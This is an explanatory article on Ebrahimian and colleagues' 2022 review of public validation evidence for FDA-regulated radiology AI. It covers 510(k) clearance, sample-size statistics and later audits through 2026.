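# Ebrahimian and colleagues' 2022 review of validation evidence for FDA-regulated radiology AI

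## How the FDA clears imaging software, and what critics had found by 2021

"FDA-regulated AI Algorithms: Trends, Strengths, and Gaps of Validation Studies" reviews the public evidence behind artificial intelligence (AI) software for medical imaging. Shadi Ebrahimian and seven co-authors published it in the journal Academic Radiology in April 2022, after it first appeared online in December 2021. They examined 118 algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and found no public validation claims or data for 17 of them.

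Validation means measuring how well a finished algorithm performs on cases that were not used to train it. Validation rigour is how good that testing was, and validation transparency is how much of it an outsider can see. A review of public documents measures transparency directly, but it measures rigour only as far as the documents are complete, and their completeness depends on the FDA's rules.

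### Three routes to market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control the FDA needs to be reasonably sure they are safe and effective. Class I devices are subject only to general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices are also subject to special controls, which can include performance standards or surveillance after sale. Class III is for devices for which these controls are not enough. Most image-processing software is in class II.

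The maker of a class III device typically needs premarket approval, which requires showing that the device is safe and effective independently of any other product. Most medical AI instead takes the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency's guidance for companies and FDA staff, calls the 510(k) standard "comparative". The company names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that its new device is substantially equivalent to it.

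FDA reviewers follow a flowchart. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If the technology is the same, the device passes. If the technology differs, the reviewers ask whether the difference raises safety or effectiveness questions that did not apply to the predicate. If so, the device cannot be cleared through the 510(k) pathway. If not, the test data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the device passes, the FDA "clears" it for sale.

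A device with no predicate can take a third route if it poses a low to moderate risk. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes this route as a pathway for novel devices that general and special controls can keep safe. Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for stroke on CT scans, took it in 2018, according to the database that Benjamens, Dhunnoo and Meskó (2020) built for *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*. A De Novo device can then serve as the predicate for later 510(k)s, which must meet the same special controls. Writers on medical AI often use "approved" for all three routes, which blurs the difference between them.

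A 510(k) does not generally require a prospective trial, meaning one that enrols its cases after the study has begun. One reason is that the FDA relies on what it has already concluded about the predicate, so the applicant mainly has to account for how the new device differs from it. The other is a 1997 statutory provision that limits the FDA to requesting the minimum information it needs to decide on equivalence and requires it to consider the "least burdensome" way of getting it. Reviewers therefore start with a description of the device, move to laboratory tests if that is not enough, then to animal or similar studies, and ask for clinical data last.

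In 2014 the FDA was requesting clinical data for less than 10 per cent of the 510(k)s in its Office of Device Evaluation. That figure excludes radiology, which a different office handled. In one example in the guidance, a change to a program affects how it analyses a patient's anatomy, so the company may have to test the program on actual patients. Imaging companies can do something close to this cheaply, because hospitals already hold millions of patient scans.

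The main weakness is that each device is compared with an earlier one. If the FDA cleared the predicate based on a modest set of stored scans, its successor may not need much stronger evidence, although the agency can raise its expectations when new signs of trouble appear. In April 2026 the FDA refused to loosen the system further by exempting certain radiology AI from 510(k) review, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

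### From the confidential file to the public summary

For example, a company seeking clearance for a program to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays assembles a file describing the program, the predicate, the proposed labelling and the tests. According to FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*, some sections take one page and others 50 or more. Most of the file is not public.

One section of a 510(k) submission, the 510(k) summary, is meant for the public. The company writes it, and the FDA eventually posts it on its website (the "FDA summary" from here on). During the review, the FDA may ask for more tests or reject a predicate, and the company then revises the summary to match. The FDA says it intends to verify the summary's accuracy and completeness. A company may file a 510(k) statement instead; the FDA encourages the summary for transparency but does not require it.

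The required contents are in section 807.92 of Title 21 of the federal regulations. According to eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, the online text of that section, every summary must give:

- the company's contact details and the date
- the names of the device
- the predicate
- a description of the device and how it works
- the intended use, including the diseases and, where appropriate, the patient population
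- a comparison of the device's technology with the predicate's

If the FDA also relied on performance data, the summary must add a "brief discussion" of the nonclinical tests, another of the clinical tests, and the conclusions from both. The clinical discussion must describe the test subjects "where applicable" and report the safety or effectiveness data. The rule does not specifically require the summary to include the number of patients or hospitals, results by age or race, or whether the study was prospective. The general standard is enough detail to understand the basis for the FDA's decision, and the agency can require other information it reasonably thinks necessary.

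The text dates from 1992, was amended in 1994, and fits software awkwardly. It requires a description of the subjects only for clinical tests, and the FDA generally counts testing an algorithm alone on stored scans as nonclinical. On that reading, a company could report the most common kind of AI validation without describing the patients whose scans it used.

For clinical evidence, the FDA's 2014 guidance goes further and recommends stating the study design, endpoints, results and number of patients at each stage. These recommendations are not binding, and following them would still leave gaps. For location, the guidance recommends stating whether the study took place inside or outside the United States, but not the number of sites. Its sample summary is for a surgical stapler rather than imaging software.

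The FDA now keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices with links to what it calls "releasable information". When the agency added 211 devices in July 2025, Carey noted in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that this information left out most of what the companies had submitted.

### What the software does and how companies test it

How much a gap in a summary matters depends on what the software does. Triage software (CADt) flags urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner. One recent example covers nine findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including bowel perforation (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). Detection software (CADe) marks suspicious areas on the image, as a DeepHealth product does for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*).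 Diagnosis software (CADx) characterises what is there, for instance by estimating how likely a lesion is to be cancer. Some products combine detection and diagnosis. In comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (ACR) lists separate regulations and product codes for these types.

Quantification software takes measurements, such as the volume of an organ. Reconstruction and enhancement software works on the image before anyone interprets it. One example is SubtleHD, which reduces noise in CT images (*Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

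The simplest test is a bench test, which involves no patients. Engineers scan a phantom, an object with known contents, and check whether the software measures it correctly or removes noise without removing detail. In a standalone test, they run the algorithm on stored patient scans and score its output against a reference answer, called the ground truth, that often comes from a panel of radiologists. Typical scores are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the algorithm detects, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it does not flag.

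In a reader study, radiologists interpret a set of cases with and without the software, and the investigators compare their accuracy. These studies mostly use stored scans too, often with disease in a larger share of cases than a clinic would see, and the radiologists may lack the patient history they would normally have. A prospective study collects its cases after it has begun, and if it takes place in ordinary practice, it can show what clinicians do with the output.

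*Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (2022) reports on 45 products for triage, detection or diagnosis, nearly all of them in radiology. Of these, 35 reached the American market on standalone tests and 10 on reader studies, and only three had prospective data. That is more worrying for some products than for others. Tests on a phantom and some stored scans can show most of a noise filter's worth, while the worth of a program that influences a cancer diagnosis depends much more on how doctors respond to it.

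Sample size matters because small tests give imprecise estimates. An algorithm that catches 45 of 50 collapsed lungs has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 96. If it catches 450 of 500, the interval narrows to about 87 to 92. The number of sites matters because an algorithm can learn features specific to one hospital. Feehan, Owen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*, describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to associate hospital identification tags on X-rays with each hospital's pneumonia rate, and then did worse at other hospitals. Prospective design matters because tests on stored scans cannot detect misuse, such as a doctor treating a decision aid as the primary diagnosis.

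### The counts of 2020 and 2021

At first it was hard even to establish which devices used AI. Benjamens and colleagues found 64 in 2020, but the FDA's announcements described only 29 of them as AI, so the researchers had to rely on other online sources for the remaining 35.

The health news site STAT published a larger count in February 2021, listing 161 AI products from 2012 to 2020. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Approved Many Medical Devices Without Making Clinical Data Public*, STAT's reporter found that the FDA had authorized products on "widely divergent amounts of clinical data". Feehan and colleagues report that public documents disclosed how much patient data the company had used for validation for 73 of the 161 products. Seven of those 73 gave the racial makeup of the study population, and 13 gave a breakdown by gender.

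*Medical AI's Hidden Data*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the test sets ranged from fewer than 100 patients to more than 15,000. It also says a few companies told STAT they had tested on large, diverse populations but had not made the information public. If they were right, a product may have had a decent study even when its public summary leaves out the details.

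Two months later, a group based mainly at Stanford University published an audit in Nature Medicine. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) later set out its results for policymakers. The group reviewed the FDA's summary documents for 130 AI devices from January 2015 to December 2020 and recorded the number of patients and sites, the type of study and the reported performance. They also gave each device a risk level from 1 to 4, following an FDA proposal, and counted levels 3 and 4 as high risk.

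Of the 130 devices, 126 had been tested only retrospectively, on cases already collected. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study. The summaries for 59 devices gave no sample size, and the median for the other 71 was 300. Only 17 device studies mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Prospective evidence has stayed scarce. In a later count, three of 1,059 radiology AI devices had registered prospective trials, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, though the Stanford audit did not use registration as its criterion.

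The audit's best-known figure is that 93 devices had no public report of a multi-site assessment. The policy brief describes these as devices without public information on the matter, but it also reports that 41 devices disclosed their number of sites, and the two groups add up to more than the 130 devices audited. The likely explanation is that four of the 41 reported a single site and were also counted among the 93. That would leave 89 devices with no public information on the number of sites.

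The same problem affects how people described the audit. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021), a news report from the university's AI institute, says that the researchers analysed the evidence "submitted" for every device, but they had analysed only the summaries. It also quotes co-author James Zou as saying that many of the algorithms "weren't evaluated very thoroughly". The sample sizes missing from the summaries do not support his claim, since the FDA may have seen them. The result on prospective studies is probably more reliable, because a company that had paid for such a study would have good reason to mention it.

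To show why the number of sites matters, Wu and colleagues also trained three versions of a model to detect collapsed lungs, one each on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, Stanford, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They then tested each version on patients from all three sites, and accuracy fell substantially on patients from sites other than the one where the version was trained.

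The gap in AUC between white and Black patients also changed. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. On the Boston patients, the gap was 0.024 for the model trained in Boston, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. The group attributed the variation between sites to patient demographics, but scanners and image formats also differ between hospitals, and the comparison does not separate these causes. The experiment demonstrates a risk, but it used research models and does not show that any cleared product had failed in this way.

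They therefore recommended making multi-site evaluation the standard, running more prospective studies that compare the device with ordinary care, and requiring surveillance after sale.

STAT's count and the Stanford audit agree closely on some figures. STAT found 73 products with a disclosed sample size, and the Stanford audit found 71. The two do not independently confirm each other, since both relied on public documents and their lists must overlap heavily. Both also covered medical AI in general. STAT's list was mostly imaging software, but it included programs that monitor heartbeats or predict fertility, which can't be tested with a phantom scan or a radiologist's reading.

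## What the 2022 review examined and found

Unlike STAT and the Stanford group, *FDA-regulated AI Algorithms* (Ebrahimian, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) covered only imaging products and examined what a radiologist could learn about each one without asking the company. Ebrahimian, the corresponding author, worked in the radiology department of Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School. The other authors were Mannudeep Kalra, Sheela Agarwal, Bernardo Bizzo, Mona Elkholy, Christoph Wald, Bibb Allen and Keith Dreyer.

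Some of the review team had ties to the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society. Agarwal was an ACR senior scientist and an adviser to Bayer Healthcare, according to his byline on a 2021 article about FDA-cleared AI in the college's magazine, ACR Bulletin. Allen belonged to the college's Data Science Institute, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology AI requires monitoring after deployment*. Two months before the review appeared in print, the college's journal published *Real-World Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Models* by Dreyer, Allen and Wald (2022). These ties are more relevant to the group's recommendations than to its counts, which come largely from FDA documents that others can recheck.

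Ebrahimian and colleagues undertook the review because the FDA had no accessible list of the AI software it regulates. Radiologists could look up a product by name in the agency's database of all regulated devices, but they couldn't browse the AI products separately. The authors blamed this for "confusion regarding the type and nature of the regulated algorithms", as quoted in Health Imaging's *Lack of transparency in FDA-regulated AI and ML imaging software*. Publications mentioning AI or machine learning had risen from about 600 in 2010 to more than 12,000, but very few of the regulated products had appeared in peer-reviewed research.

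In 2020 the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute set up a catalogue of cleared imaging AI. By May 2021 it listed 94 products from 65 companies, most of them startups with a single product. Each entry gave the manufacturer, body area, type of scan, predicate, performance testing and clinical validation, with a link to the FDA summary. The review recorded much the same information, so its authors may well have built on the catalogue, although they do not mention it in their abstract.

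### How the audit worked

Ebrahimian and colleagues covered the period from 2008 to April 2021. They found 127 regulated software products for imaging and judged 118 (93 per cent) to be AI or machine learning and the other nine to be conventional software. They used evidence from the FDA's 510(k) documents and the companies' product websites. Including the websites makes the audit a little more generous than one based on FDA summaries alone, because a company could get credit for test results that it posted online but left out of its summary.

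For each product they recorded the company, the clearance date, the indications for use, the body area and the type of scan. They also noted the disease it targets and the specific finding it looks for, such as trauma and fracture. They then sorted the products by technique into four groups:

- triage (CADt)
- detection, characterisation or both
- image acquisition or improvement
- image processing/quantification (IPQ), for software that processes or measures images

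To assess validation, Ebrahimian and colleagues recorded whether clinical data existed, their type and strength, and whether they were publicly available. Where a company gave details, they also recorded the number of patients or studies, the sensitivity, specificity, accuracy or AUC, and how the company had established the ground truth.

The FDA summary for Visage Breast Density, a mammography product, illustrates the kind of evidence Ebrahimian and colleagues had to work with. According to an online digest of the summary by Innolitics, the software was tested on two sets, one of 500 studies and one of 700, from "two different sites". The company, Visage Imaging, stated no numerical pass mark. It reported that the software's accuracy, overall and in each density category, was similar to the predicate's. A "study" is one examination, and a patient can have several, so the 1,200 studies may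 or may not represent more than 1,000 patients. Ebrahimian and colleagues recorded "patients or studies" but reported their main size result in patients, and their abstract does not explain how they converted one into the other.

The analysis consisted of pivot tables and charts, which count the products and show that their number grew between 2008 and 2021. It did not test whether newer products had better evidence than older ones, or whether riskier products had larger studies.

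### The results

The review found no validation claims or data for 17 of the 118 algorithms (14 per cent). The full article, as quoted by Health Imaging, describes these products as having no details of validation studies or of the patient datasets used for training or testing. The other 101 (86 per cent) had published data or a claim, but not necessarily data, and a claim could be as little as a sentence saying that the software had passed its tests.

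Nine of the 118 (8 per cent) had validation datasets of more than 1,000 patients. The other 109 include the 17 with nothing public and presumably others whose documents mention a test without giving its size, so they can't all be counted as having small tests.

Health Imaging adds that most validation datasets had fewer than 500 patients, but it does not say whether this is a majority of all 118 products or only of those with a disclosed dataset size. The first reading would mean that at least 60 products had a publicly reported test of that size, while the second could mean far fewer. Health Imaging also reports that most products lacked any demographic information about the patients, again without giving a number.

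Neither the abstract nor Health Imaging gives a count of products tested at more than one site, or of products tested prospectively. Ebrahimian and colleagues may have recorded both under the "type" and "strength" of validation, but these sources don't support attributing a figure for either to them. Later writers have generally distinguished this review from the Stanford audit. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, cite Ebrahimian's group for the information missing from FDA summaries and the Stanford audit for the shortage of prospective evaluations.

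The largest group, IPQ, had 59 products, half the total. Triage software had 27 (23 per cent). If each product went into one group, that leaves 32 (27 per cent) for detection, characterisation and image improvement together. Health Imaging ranks detection second instead of triage, perhaps because triage software must detect something before flagging a scan. Most of the products worked on CT or MRI scans and focused on one part of the body, most often the brain, breasts or lungs.

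### Why the number of patients matters

No statistical rule makes 1,000 patients the right number. Sensitivity is measured only on the patients who have the disease, and they can be a small part of the total. If 10 per cent of 500 patients have the disease, sensitivity is calculated from only 50 people, as in the earlier example of collapsed lungs.

The confidence intervals in that example are Wilson intervals, which behave well in small samples. With *n* diseased patients and a detected share *p*, the limits are:

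(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 per cent interval, *z* is 1.96. In each row below, the software detects 90 per cent of the diseased patients.

| Test | Patients with the disease | Detected | 95 per cent interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients | 100 | 90 | about 83 to 94 per cent |
| 500 patients | 50 | 45 | about 79 to 96 per cent |
| A subgroup of 100 patients | 10 | 9 | about 60 to 98 per cent |

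Doubling the test from 500 to 1,000 patients narrows the interval by only about 30 per cent. The last row is more worrying, because nine detections out of ten are consistent with a product that misses almost nobody in that subgroup, but also with one that misses four in ten.

Specificity can be estimated more precisely here because 450 of the 500 patients are healthy. If the software correctly leaves 405 of them unflagged, the interval for specificity is about 87 to 92 per cent. Companies can also estimate sensitivity more precisely by choosing their cases. If half of a set of 300 stored scans show the disease and the software finds 135 of those 150, the interval is about 84 to 94 per cent. This is slightly narrower than the interval from 1,000 patients at 10 per cent prevalence. The 1,000-patient threshold is therefore a rough measure of precision, and the number of diseased patients, where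 companies reported it, would have been a better one.

Larger tests matter most for comparing groups of patients. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) used the Wilson formula to calculate how many patients would be needed to test a tuberculosis detector separately in men and women. Assuming 10 per cent prevalence, 90 per cent sensitivity and a margin of five percentage points either way, they found that the test would need 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex, and therefore 1,399 patients per sex, or 2,798 in all. A product could be tested on well over 1,000 patients, the mark used in the 2022 review, and still fall far short of this total.

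Software with a good overall score can also perform poorly in a subgroup. Walston and colleagues show that a subgroup's sensitivity can be as low as 1 − (1 − S)/x, where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of the test set. Their example is a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84 per cent, tested on groups in which 47 per cent of the patients were women. The software misses 16 out of 100 diseased patients. If 47 of the 100 are women and all 16 missed patients are women, it detects 31 of the 47, or 66 per cent. For a group making up 14 per cent of the patients, sensitivity could be as low as zero.

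These are limits rather than estimates, and there is no evidence that the misses are distributed this way. But an outsider cannot calculate even these limits without knowing x, and most companies in the 2022 review gave no demographic information.

### What "cannot be inferred" means

Ebrahimian and colleagues conclude that the clinical use of "several" algorithms is difficult to justify because there is too little public information about them. Without it, they write, any bias and the algorithms' generalizability, or how well they work on patients and scanners other than those they were developed on, "cannot be inferred".

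The claim is sound as it applies to outsiders. A radiologist who does not know whose scans a company used cannot judge whether they resemble those at their own hospital. The claim is weaker for products whose documents give a dataset size, a score and a description of the patients, though the word "several" allows for such exceptions. It does not show whether the products work. An algorithm with no public data may have done very well in a large test or badly in a small one, and the review cannot show which.

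More disclosure would not establish whether an algorithm will work at a given institution. Agarwal wrote in ACR Bulletin, some months before the review came out, that no one can tell this from the FDA clearance details alone. The details can offer hints, such as whether the company trained the software on images from the same make of scanner. She also cited a survey by the ACR's Data Science Institute in which 95 per cent of current AI users reported inconsistent accuracy when they used cleared algorithms on their own data. The survey is some evidence of a problem with generalizability, but it rests on users' impressions and does not show how much accuracy varied.

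A hospital can also ask the company for more than the public record contains, or run its own test, which weakens the step from "cannot be inferred" to "difficult to justify". Bizzo, Ebrahimian and colleagues (2022) built a system for running such tests and described it in *Validation pipeline for machine learning algorithm assessment for multiple vendors*, published the same month as the review's print version. The hospital gathers its own scans, removes patients' identities and has its readers mark the correct answers. Each company's algorithm then runs as a "black box" on a separate part of the hospital's server, so that no scans leave the building. The system compares the output with the readers' answers and calculates recall (also called sensitivity) and precision, the share of the algorithm's findings that are real.

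The group tested three companies' products in this way and found that they varied widely in how well they detected and classified lung nodules. The trial was small, covering three products at one institution, but it produced a local comparison that public documents could not. Many hospitals may not have the staff and computing for such testing, so the public record matters more to them.

### The mixture of products, and other limits

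The most serious weakness in the headline figures is that they combine products that need different kinds of test. Diab and Lotter, two researchers interviewed in AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* (SaMD is "software as a medical device"), object that proposals for better regulation often treat AI as a single technology. Image-producing software, such as a noise filter, is harder to score than software that gives a yes or no, because standard accuracy measures do not fully capture whether an image is good enough for diagnosis. For quantification software, FDA guidance implies that tests on phantoms alone may sometimes be sufficient, so a maker could follow the guidance and have no patients to report. However, Lotter has the impression that the FDA now requires tests on real clinical data for all AI devices, which would make the guidance a less convincing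 reason for newer products to lack patient data.

Half of the 118 products were in the IPQ group, and the abstract does not give the types of the 17 products that had no public evidence. If all 17 were IPQ software, 29 per cent of that group would lack public evidence and every triage product would have some. If they were all triage products, 63 per cent of the triage group would lack it. The second case would be far more alarming, since triage software affects which patient's scan a radiologist reads first. The actual split is presumably somewhere in between.

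Youssef and colleagues dealt with the problem by excluding 200 of 298 cleared radiology devices. The FDA classes these 200 as image management and processing systems, and one reason for excluding them was that not all of them need human-labelled data for their development. That class is not identical to the IPQ group, but a similar rule would probably have removed a large part of the 2022 sample.

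It is also unclear whether the review counted products or clearances. The 94 products in the ACR's catalogue had 111 clearances, because the FDA had cleared updated versions of some. If Ebrahimian and colleagues counted clearances, a few products appear in their 118 more than once. The abstract gives no rule for deciding which software counted as AI, a judgement that Benjamens and colleagues had already found difficult. Neither problem is likely to change the findings much. The websites are a less stable source than the FDA's documents because companies can rewrite them at any time, so an audit a year later might have found more or less information on them.

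Ebrahimian and colleagues suggested that companies with regulated algorithms provide more details of their validation data, "perhaps including this on the ACR website". Agarwal had already expressed hope that the ACR's catalogue would include such information when it became available. The ACR had an interest in the success of its own catalogue, but a single source would also have saved radiologists from searching separate FDA files and company websites. The benefit to them would depend on what the companies chose to post. Radiologists could not calculate the intervals above from a patient total alone, because they would need the number of diseased patients, overall and in each subgroup.

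## How later studies used and extended the review, 2022 to 2026

Three papers that cite the review repeat its criticism about missing information, then make their own arguments. The larger audits that followed were influenced more by the Stanford group, which had made a similar argument in April 2021, eight months before Ebrahimian and colleagues.

### What the citing papers took from it

Giansanti (2022) discussed the review in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Digital Radiology in the Scientific Literature*, five months after it appeared in print. Giansanti, who works at Italy's national health institute, searched for reviews on the regulation of radiology AI and kept 14 of the 16 found. One short paragraph covers Ebrahimian and colleagues' review, mentioning the growing number of products and the conclusion that outsiders cannot judge bias or generalizability from the public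 data. The paragraph leaves out the 17 algorithms with no public evidence and gives the number of products as 127 instead of 118.

Giansanti then recommends publishing more information about these devices and their tests. The review supports this, but so does another paper in the same set. In that paper, Muehlematter compared American and European approvals and asked for more transparency and a freely accessible database.

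Giansanti also co-authored *The Integration of Deep Learning in Radiotherapy* (2024), an umbrella review (a review of systematic reviews) of AI in cancer radiotherapy. In it, Lastrucci, Wandael and colleagues closely paraphrase the 2022 paragraph to argue that developers need external datasets. Their evidence about radiotherapy came from the systematic reviews, one of which found small samples and a high risk of bias. Because the two papers share an author, they are weak evidence of wide influence.

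Youssef and colleagues at Stanford cited the review on the subject of missing information, then looked for one further item, the labelling instructions used in developing imaging algorithms. These algorithms often learn from scans that people have labelled, and the instructions determine what counts as, say, a nodule. The group searched the summaries, websites and publications for 98 triage, detection and diagnosis devices and found no labelling instructions for any of them.

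They also looked for how each device's ground truth was defined. They found no definition for 56 of the 98 devices, and for another 27 they found a mention of experts but not the experts' qualifications. The other 15 used firmer evidence, which was a biopsy in seven cases, an established clinical standard in five and a measurement from a medical device in three. These differences affect how to read the accuracy figures that companies publish, since 90 per cent agreement with biopsies is much better evidence than 90 per cent agreement with unnamed readers.

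Youssef and colleagues also traced the devices' predicates in a family tree. All 25 devices for diagnosis, with or without detection, led back to two De Novo devices, QuantX for breast lesions and OsteoDetect for bone fractures. The clinical task sometimes changed between generations. Transpara, which detects breast lesions, used OsteoDetect as its predicate, and a program for collapsed lungs used another fracture detector, BoneView. Youssef and colleagues accept that these comparisons may meet the FDA's definition of substantial equivalence. But if the summary for the lung program contains no test data, a radiologist will not learn much from the data on its predicate.

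Researchers who ran later audits mostly overlooked the review. Lin, Jain and colleagues' *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) cites the Stanford audit but not the review. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu call their *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (2025) the first study to focus on FDA-regulated radiology devices, although Ebrahimian and colleagues had published one almost four years earlier.

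### The audits that followed

The closest successor came from a team led by Mihir Khunte at Brown University, which read the FDA summaries of 151 imaging algorithms cleared between 2008 and 2021. Allegretto reports in a trade-press article, *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, that 64.2 per cent of the algorithms were validated with clinical data. The data came from several centres for 33.8 per cent of the algorithms and from one centre for 2 per cent; the number of centres was not specified for the rest. Patient demographics were provided for only 4 per cent, and scanner specifications for 5.3 per cent.

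The 64 per cent is compatible with the 86 per cent in the 2022 review, because the review also counted company websites and bare claims. Khunte's team added figures for demographics and the number of sites.

In 2024 a University of North Carolina group, with Sammy Chouffani El Fassi as first author, extended the count to 521 devices from all of medicine, three quarters of them in radiology. MedTech Dive gives the period as 1995 to 2022. AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds* reports that 226 devices (43 per cent) lacked published clinical validation data. The group found prospective validation for 148 devices, retrospective validation for 144 and randomized trials for 22. These total 314, more than the 295 devices with published data, so some must be counted twice, most likely because randomized trials are also prospective.

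Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, tried to separate companies that ran no study from those that did not mention one. Of 903 devices, 505 had a clinical performance study, 218 had a statement that none was done, and 180 had no information either way. Running no study is sometimes reasonable, for example for software that only arranges scans into a work list.

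Sivakumar and colleagues returned to radiology alone, with 717 devices. They found prospective testing for 33 and clinical testing for 208. They also found that companies had tested the software together with a human operator for only 56 devices (8 per cent), a kind of test that bears directly on how radiologists use these products.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched the FDA's summary pages for identifiers from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public trial registry, and found them for 34 devices. They describe the 34 studies as registered prospective trials, but they classify four as retrospective in their own breakdown. The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 trials, and a process measure such as workflow in three. The other three measured a patient outcome, a category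 that includes death, serious illness and quality of life. Nine of the trials enrolled fewer than 100 people.

Two more audits each covered more than 1,000 FDA summaries. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract study details from 1,227 summaries. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, including fairness and explainability, and found none with evidence on all six.

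In the table, "prospective" includes randomized trials, and each percentage is a share of all the devices in the audit.

| Audit | Devices and cut-off | Source of the evidence | Prospective | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford audit | 130, to December 2020 | FDA summaries | 4 (3 per cent) | Median test of 300 patients, where disclosed |
| Khunte's team, via Allegretto | 151 imaging algorithms, to 2021 | FDA summaries | No figure | 4 per cent with patient demographics |
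| Chouffani El Fassi's group, via AuntMinnie | 521, to 2022 | Published validation data | 148 (28 per cent) | 226 without published clinical validation |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | FDA summaries | 53 (8 per cent) | 31 with patient demographics |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, to June 2024 | FDA summaries | 33 (5 per cent) | 56 tested with a human operator |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | FDA website | 53 (6 per cent) | 218 with an explicit "no clinical study" |
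| Li and colleagues | 1,227, to July 2025 | FDA summaries, read by a language model | About 10 per cent | Multi-site mentions up from 20 to over 50 per cent |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | Trial registrations linked from FDA summary pages | 30 (2 per cent) | 3 with a patient outcome as main endpoint |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105 summaries, 2021 to 2025 | FDA summaries | No figure | 174 with multi-site or external evidence |

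### Why the prospective rates run from 2 to 28 per cent

Differences in which devices were sampled explain little of this spread, because the samples overlap heavily. Lin and colleagues covered a period that ended about seven months later than the North Carolina group's and included 170 more devices, yet they found prospective evidence for 53 devices, compared with the other group's 148. Including more devices cannot lower that count, so the two groups must have looked in different places or applied different definitions.

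The two counts probably differ mainly because the groups looked in different places. Lin and colleagues took the timing of data collection from FDA summaries, and 386 of the 691 summaries did not give it. They found peer-reviewed research on 272 devices but did not use it to fill in the missing study designs. AuntMinnie describes the North Carolina figure as a count of published validation data, which could include journal articles, though it does not say exactly what the group searched. If the figure does include them, both counts could be right, with most of the prospective evidence outside the summaries.

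The choice of denominator can change the rate almost as much. Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective studies, 12 of them randomized. That is 6 per cent of their 903 devices, 10 per cent of the 505 with a clinical study and 22 per cent of the 246 for which the company also stated the design. The 22 per cent would be a fair estimate only if companies that did not state their design ran prospective studies as often as those that did. That seems unlikely, since companies have reason to mention a prospective study.

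Studies also define their terms differently. Sivakumar and colleagues found "clinical testing" for 29 per cent of radiology devices, while Windecker and colleagues found a "clinical performance study" for 56 per cent of devices in general. One possible reason is that some auditors follow the FDA in excluding tests on stored scans, while others count any test on patient data. The label "prospective" is not reliable either. Of the 33 radiology devices with prospective testing, only 15 also had clinical testing by Sivakumar's definition. Li and colleagues rechecked one of the few devices the Stanford audit had classed as prospective and decided that it should not count, because the company had used contrived samples.

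The count from trial registries is the lowest, and it is almost certainly too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only three radiology devices, but Sivakumar and colleagues had found prospective tests for 33 in a smaller sample. Either the companies did not register most of those tests or the registration numbers were missing from the FDA's pages. Trials that began after clearance would be missing too. Youssef and colleagues, who searched journals, found two randomized trials among only 98 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed studies, so their title is stronger than their method supports, which shows only that they could find registered trials for three devices.

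The recent audits support a reasonable range of 5 to 10 per cent for prospective testing that a reader can find in FDA documents, and this is a minimum. The 28 per cent figure is a better guide to prospective evidence available anywhere, but it depends on one group's definition. None of these rates suggests that prospective testing is normal.

### What changed over the years

Prospective testing has not become noticeably more common. Li and colleagues put it at around 10 per cent throughout the period they studied, and Lin and colleagues found no difference in the mix of prospective and retrospective studies between devices cleared before 2021 and those cleared later.

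Li's result deserves some weight because the group used the same method for every year. They compared the language model's answers with the Stanford group's hand-made labels for 130 devices and found 97 per cent agreement on prospective design and 86 per cent on multi-site testing. On a further 78 devices, human readers confirmed 82 per cent of the model's "prospective" labels. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but the method would probably have detected a large rise.

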